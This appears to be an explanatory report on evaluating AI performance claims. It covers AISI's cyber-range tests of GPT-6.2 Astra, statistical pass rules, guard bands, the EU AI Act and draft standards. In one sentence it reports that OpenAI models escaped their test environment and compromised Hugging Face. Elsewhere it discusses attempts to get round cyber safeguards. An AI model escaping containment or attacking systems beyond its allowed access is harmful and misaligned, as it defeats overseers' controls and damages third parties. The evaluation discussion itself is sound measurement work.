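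OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute specifies that the models' cyber safeguards were off. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the other conditions. Each one limits the conclusion in a different way:

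| Condition | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | The underlying model has the capability | What someone could do with the public product |
| Automated protection, but no active defenders | The model can overcome these fixed defences | Whether a security team would have noticed and stopped it |
| Better starting access than intended, through a configuration error | The model can succeed from that position | Whether it would have succeeded from the intended one |
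| Small network without cloud services or real users, and with older patches | The model can compromise this network | How often it would succeed against real organisations |

The lack of defenders matters because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team time to respond. According to Zorz, AISI thinks a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve performance, so other test conditions may have made the result too low. The result is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on success against real companies.

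The comparison between models is more reliable. All three were tested on the same range, so its favourable conditions cannot by themselves explain why two succeeded and one did not.

A measurement can depend on whether the system tested includes safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI measured the model, but a figure for the public product would have to include those refusals. Multiplying AISI's and OpenAI's results would not give that figure, because a model can accept a request and still fail to complete the attack.

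For the 12 successes, Wilson's 95% interval runs from 76% to 100%. This interval reflects random variation between runs on this one network. Results from one network can't provide an interval for hardened networks in general, so testing a second network with a different design would be more informative than a thirteenth run on this one. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also depends on excluding unfinished runs. Counting one of them as a failure would lower the bottom of its interval from 74% to 65%.

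### Best and typical performance

Zero Energy supports a claim about *best achievable performance*, which is what a system can do under favourable conditions. *Typical performance* is its average performance across the cases and set-ups of ordinary use. Keller and colleagues list how to separate best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability as an open question in AI measurement.

The domain of a best-performance claim is the set of conditions the evaluator allows, such as the tools, number of attempts and budget, and the claim doesn't need a reference distribution. One genuine success proves that the system can do the task under those conditions. The uncertainty is one-sided, because a better set-up might achieve more, and the spread between runs does not show how much more. For the same reason, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are only weak evidence that it could never succeed.

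OpenAI words its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability as a claim of this kind. A model reaches the threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal, regardless of how often customers ask for this. AISI believes its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, although the threshold refers to multiple targets and Zero Energy is a single network.

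A claim about typical performance needs a reference distribution and a two-sided interval. An earlier AISI range, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, illustrates the difference between best and typical performance. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Its best result was therefore all 32 steps, while its success rate per attempt was 30%, with an interval of 11% to 60%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%, with an interval of 44% to 99%.

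The figure that matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to get into a locked system knows when an attempt works, so several attempts are useful. A client who receives five draft contracts, only one of which is sound, gains little without a lawyer to identify it.

Measurements of speed and cost need the same care. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the median cost was $168. The fastest time tends to fall as the evaluator adds runs, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how many there were. The median does not tend to fall this way. With 12 runs, the range from the third-fastest to the third-slowest time is an approximately 96% confidence interval for the underlying median.

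Some capability claims specify both a required reliability and a limit on effort. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. AISI's estimate is therefore an unreliable guide to what a well-funded user could achieve.

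### Tools, permissions and environment

For an agent, the operating domain has to cover what the system can do as well as what people ask of it. An imaginary agent that handles a company's invoices might have these entries:

| Part of the domain | Boundary | How to enforce or check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Invoices from registered suppliers | Compare each invoice with the supplier list |
| Tools | Email search and the accounting program | The scaffold offers no others |
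| Permissions | May prepare payments but not send them | Account settings in the accounting program |
| Environment | Company server without internet access | Try to connect from inside |
| Budget | 30 minutes per invoice | The scaffold stops the run |

This makes part of an agent's domain easier to control than a vehicle's, which includes conditions such as rain that the operator cannot prevent. A company can withhold tools to keep an agent's actions within limits it has tested, even if the model accepts any text.

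Changing the tools available to a model can change its test results. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which only Anthropic's Claude Mythos broke all the way into a live network. A cheap scaffold then closed the gap between the models, so the original ranking applied only to models without that scaffold.

An agent's permissions may change the consequences of its errors without changing its error rate. If the invoice agent can only draft payments and gets 1% of them wrong, a clerk can catch the mistakes before the payments are sent. With permission to send payments, the agent would lose money at the same error rate. A minimum performance requirement that is adequate for one set of permissions may therefore be too low for another.

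The environment includes the programs and documents the agent works with. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* describes OSWorld, a benchmark that tests agents on Ubuntu, Windows and macOS with common programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. A good score on OSWorld is direct evidence that an agent can use those programs, but not that it can use a company's own accounting software.

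Evaluators also have to check that the actual environment matches its description. AISI's range had a configuration error that gave the models unintended access. PYMNTS reports a more serious case, in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. For the invoice agent, a tester should try to reach the internet from the company server before the first run and after every change to the network.

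## What should a performance claim state, and when does it pass?

A buyer, certifier or regulator has to decide whether a system is good enough to use. The simplest rule is to accept it if its score reaches the minimum performance requirement. This rule wrongly accepts some systems and wrongly rejects others, because chance can put a score close to the requirement on either side of it.

Someone has to set the requirement first. Schweighofer and colleagues derive initial thresholds from the business case and any legal obligations, then adjust them after a risk analysis. Each threshold needs a metric that an evaluator can calculate on independent test data. Requirements without one, such as how easily a user can take control of the system, need a qualitative assessment.

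### Testing a score against the requirement

Suppose the requirement is an accuracy of 90% and a system gets 94% of its test cases right. In a worked example from Schweighofer and colleagues, the evaluator tries to rule out the possibility that the system falls short. The hypotheses concern the true accuracy, meaning the accuracy across the whole operating domain:

H₀: true accuracy ≤ 90%

H₁: true accuracy > 90%

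The system passes if a result this good would have less than a 5% chance of occurring under H₀.

| Correct answers | Observed accuracy | One-sided 95% lower bound | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 of 100 | 94% | 88.5% | 0.117 | Fails |
| 188 of 200 | 94% | 90.4% | 0.032 | Passes |

The p-value is the probability that a system with an accuracy of exactly 90% would get at least 94 out of 100 right. That would happen in about one in nine tests, which is too often to rule out an accuracy of 90%. The lower bound is 88.5% because a system with any lower accuracy would get 94 or more right less than 5% of the time.

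Schweighofer and colleagues state both hypotheses in terms of the observed accuracy. They can't mean this, because the observed accuracy is 94% in both tests, and nobody needs a hypothesis test to show that 94% exceeds 90%. Their calculations are correct for the hypotheses above.

A failed test doesn't show that the system falls short. If it gets 94 of 100 cases right, the best estimate of its accuracy is 94%, but the test is too small to rule out 90%. The pass mark is 96 correct answers for 100 cases and 188 for 200. A system with a true accuracy of 94% would pass the smaller test only 28% of the time and the larger one 58%. A developer who expects an accuracy of 94% and wants an 80% chance of passing needs about 300 cases.

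### Proving that failures are rare

Safety requirements often take the form of a maximum error rate, such as 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance that n independent cases contain no failure is 0.99ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 cases without a failure. Showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases, and showing one below 0.01% takes about 30,000. The cases also have to be independent, so 299 frames from one video would not qualify.

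Even a system with an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the maximum allowed, would fail this test about a quarter of the time. The evaluator can reduce this risk by running a larger test that allows some errors, such as up to one error in 473 cases or up to two in 628. With the 628-case test, the same system would fail less than 3% of the time.

The evaluator has to choose one of these rules in advance. If they planned 299 cases but extended the test to 473 after seeing one failure, hoping for no more, a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

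Missed failures also increase the number of test cases an evaluator needs. If the people or programs marking the results detect only 80% of failures, an error rate of 1% looks like 0.8%, and the evaluator needs 373 cases with no detected failures instead of 299.

### Guard bands

The tests above account only for chance in the selection of cases and in the system's answers. A guard band can account for everything in the uncertainty budget. JCGM's 2012 guide to conformity assessment defines a guard band as the interval between the limit for the true value and the limit for the measured value. TÜV AUSTRIA's statistical test has an implicit guard band, because its pass mark is 6 points above the requirement with 100 cases and 4 points above it with 200.

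A common choice is to set the guard band equal to the expanded uncertainty U, with k = 2. If the measurand is normally distributed around the measured value, a system that scores exactly at the pass mark then has a 2.3% chance of falling short of the requirement, and one with a better score has a smaller chance.

In the running example, the model scores 80% with a combined standard uncertainty of 3.47 points, and the buyer requires 75%. The chance that the model's accuracy is below 75% is about 7.5%. An evaluator who counted only the uncertainty from question sampling would estimate it at 4%. A guard band of 6.9 points raises the pass mark to 81.9%, so the model fails.

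With 1,000 questions instead of 198, the guard band would shrink to 4.7 points and the same 80% score would pass. But the prompt and scoring components keep the guard band at 4 points or more no matter how many questions the evaluator adds, so a model that scores below 79% could not pass until someone reduces those components.

Like the GUM, JCGM's guide assumes that the evaluator has already corrected known errors, such as faults in the answer key.

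The guide also describes rules without a guard band. Under *simple acceptance*, or shared risk, the item passes if the measured value meets the requirement. Near the limit, up to half of such decisions can be wrong. Legal metrologists, who check instruments such as shop scales, have made this risk tolerable by capping U at a third of the largest permitted error. An AI buyer could also cap U, say at 3 points. The evaluator in the running example could not get U that low by adding questions alone.

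Electrical testing laboratories often ignore uncertainty when deciding whether an item passes. They use a well-understood test method, keep instruments and room conditions within set limits, and assume that the remaining uncertainty is negligible. AI leaderboards with a fixed prompt and scaffold resemble this practice, but the measured effects of the test set-up show that their remaining uncertainty is often not negligible.

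### Who bears the risk

The *consumer's risk* is the chance of accepting a system that falls short, and the *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting one that meets the requirement. For the 90% requirement, consider one system with a true accuracy of 88% and another with 94%:

| Pass mark | 88% system passes | 94% system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 33% | 4% |
| 96 of 100 | 0.5% | 72% |
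| 188 of 200 | 0.4% | 42% |

Raising the pass mark from 90 to 96 moves almost all of the risk from buyers to developers. Only a larger test, or some other reduction in uncertainty, can lower the risk for both. Developers therefore have a reason to pay for larger tests when the rule protects the buyer. They have less reason under simple acceptance, because a noisy test benefits a developer with a mediocre system.

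The number of bad systems that reach the market also depends on what developers submit. Suppose the pass mark is 90 correct out of 100, and every system submitted has an accuracy of either 88% or 94%. If one in ten submitted systems is an 88% system, about 4% of those that pass will be 88% systems. If half are, the share rises to 26%, so a certifier can't calculate it from the test procedure alone.

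Sometimes the burden of proof should go the other way. JCGM gives the example of a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit, police should issue a ticket only at readings of about 107 km/h or more. A regulator who wants to withdraw an AI system from the market might need similar proof. With the uncertainty of the running example and a requirement of 75%, only a score below about 68% would clearly show that the model falls short, and only a score above 82% would clearly show that it doesn't. Between those scores, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. JCGM rightly treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision, since statistics can't determine how much worse it is to accept a bad system than to reject a good one.

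### Several requirements or subgroups

A certifier usually tests more than one requirement. Suppose a system has to reach 90% in each of ten patient groups, and its accuracy is exactly 90% in all of them. If the evaluator tests each group at the 5% level on separate cases, the chance that at least one group passes by luck is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error by the number of tests, here 5% / 10 = 0.5% for each group. This keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 5%, but raises the pass mark from 188 to 191 correct out of 200 cases. A group with a true accuracy of 94% would then pass 23% of the time instead of 58%. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend controlling the error across all the tests together, but note that Bonferroni can be too strict when there are many tests.

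Whether an evaluator needs the correction depends on what the certificate claims. If it lists the groups for which the system has passed, the evaluator needs the correction because a hospital may rely on any one of those entries. If the system must pass in all ten groups to get any certificate, the correction is unnecessary. A system that falls short in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of getting the certificate.

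An all-or-nothing certificate has the opposite problem. A system with a true accuracy of 94% in every group would have about a 0.4% chance of passing all ten uncorrected tests of 200 cases each. With 650 cases per group, or 6,500 in total, the chance would be about 85%. A certifier who adds subgroups without adding cases is therefore likely to reject nearly every system.

Repeated attempts create the same problem as multiple groups. A system that is exactly 90% accurate passes the 200-case test 3.2% of the time. If its developer can resubmit it for a fresh test whenever it fails, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 28%. A certifier can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or tightening the level with each one. Updated systems also need new tests, so Schweighofer and colleagues list monitoring and continuous updating among the settings where the problem arises.

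### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets no numerical pass mark for accuracy. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their lifecycle, which according to *Recital 74* depends on the intended purpose and the state of the art. Providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with metrology and benchmarking authorities.

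The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the instructions must contain. It comes fairly close to a description of an operating domain and its influencing factors:

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy against which the provider tested the system "and which can be expected"
- known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy
- where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people
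- where appropriate, specifications for the input data

The second and third items matter most for a performance claim. Suppose a provider measures 80% on clean questions and knows that typing errors lower the score by 6 points. Since typing errors are a foreseeable circumstance, the instructions should mention them.

Neither article mentions measurement uncertainty or requires an interval, so the instructions could report both 80% ± 1 point and 80% ± 7 points as 80%. The articles also don't require providers to state how often each condition occurs, so a provider can describe the limits of the domain without giving a reference distribution.

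These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, as the National Law Review reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new start date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that already come under EU safety law. *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same two dates for the accuracy duties.

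### Draft European standards

Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms an auditor can check. The general standard on accuracy will be prEN 18229-4 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as a source of terminology, requirements and guidance for companies in any sector. That description doesn't mention uncertainty, an operating domain or a rule for passing.

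The standard is at an early stage. Guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still refers to an earlier plan to combine accuracy and robustness in part 2 of the series. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body opened its project for the separate accuracy part only on 4 August 2026.

The computer vision standard, prEN 18281, is further along. The European standards bodies circulated the March draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for comment. It defines about 40 metrics, from plain accuracy to measures of how well a system tracks moving objects, and explains which suit which task. Its scope section describes the metrics as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" that don't by themselves guarantee stable performance in every context of use.

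That description of a performance figure is sound, and a regulator could usefully require it beside every declared accuracy. But the draft's contents list has no clause on the uncertainty of a score or on defining an operating domain. The nearest entry is expected calibration error, which concerns the model's confidence in its predictions rather than the uncertainty of its score. Under the draft, the intended context and the consequences of error inform how metrics are chosen and weighted, so a developer who follows it still needs a separate method for deciding whether a result is good enough.

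### American, international and Chinese guidance

NIST AI 800-2, the main American document on running benchmarks, is voluntary and still a draft. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, but NIST's outline includes no step for defining an operating domain or deciding whether a system passes. The companion publication, AI 800-3, covers calculating uncertainty.

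The draft has already influenced other guidance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies with ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the network's first list of agreed practices and open questions, published in February. In July the network published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a fuller document for third-party evaluators that builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the draft.

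The network asks evaluators to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals with their results, but only in a single bullet point under debugging. Elsewhere it recommends running each question several times, calculating how many questions are needed, and having humans check a sample of a judge's marks. Evaluators should also record the model version, provider, code version, prompts and settings. Another evaluator could repeat the test from such a record, but rarely from a leaderboard entry.

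The network advises evaluators to tune prompts or settings on different questions from those they use for the final score, so that they don't report the luckiest set-up. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20–30% of the questions for the final score, but this makes the score less precise. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, that leaves 40 to 59 questions, and the interval around a score of 80% widens from ±5.6 points to between ±10 and ±12. For a test this small, an evaluator would do better to tune on questions from another source.

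The network's advice on the operating domain is that evaluators should state what the test covers and excludes, and approximate real use as far as is practical. The network does not ask for a reference distribution. Interpreting results, including deciding when a system passes, is out of scope. Tests of agents are also out of scope, although much of the advice applies to them.

In May 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation and National Development and Reform Commission issued a guideline on AI metrology. It covers six areas, including technical standards for metrology and a measurement services industry (Xinhua, *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building*, 2026). According to Tang's *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (2026), the problems it addresses include algorithmic "black boxes" and a shortage of data.

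Huanqiu's *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* reports that the authorities want AI performance to be measurable, comparable and traceable. They plan reference and test datasets, measurement standards for AI, and work in 14 fields such as manufacturing, transport and healthcare. The healthcare work includes the reliability of diagnostic algorithms. These accounts do not mention measurement uncertainty, operating domains or pass marks. But metrological traceability requires a stated uncertainty at every link in the calibration chain, so if the authorities mean "traceable" in that sense, they will have to address uncertainty. Reference datasets could also give laboratories a common point of comparison.

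### A model statement

An evaluator can combine the useful parts of these texts in one short statement. Article 13 supplies the conditions of use, the network's advice supplies the version and settings, and the metrologists' guides supply the interval and the decision rule. The statement should also list what the interval omits, so that readers can judge whether an omitted effect matters for their own use. For the running example, with an imaginary model, version and dates, it could read:

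> Model M, version 3.2, answers 80% of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions correctly, with an expanded uncertainty of ±6.9 points (k = 2, roughly 95% coverage). This figure applies to English questions in biology, physics and chemistry that would pass the same selection as those in GPQA Diamond, under any sensible wording of the prompt. It does not apply to open-ended questions, other languages or laboratory work. The evaluator ran the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond once, on 12 October 2026, using one prompt, the provider's default temperature, high reasoning effort and no tools. A rule-based scoring program, version 1.4, marked 158 answers as correct. The interval covers the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers (standard uncertainty 2.84 points), prompt wording (1.73 points, from the evaluator's judgement that wording moves the score by no more than 3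 points) and scoring mistakes (1.0 point, from hand checks of earlier tests). It omits errors in the answer key, any advantage from questions that appeared in the model's training data, differences between these questions and those of a particular user, and the effect of changing the model version, provider or reasoning effort. The requirement is 75% and the guard band is 6.9 points, so the model does not reach the pass mark of 81.9%.
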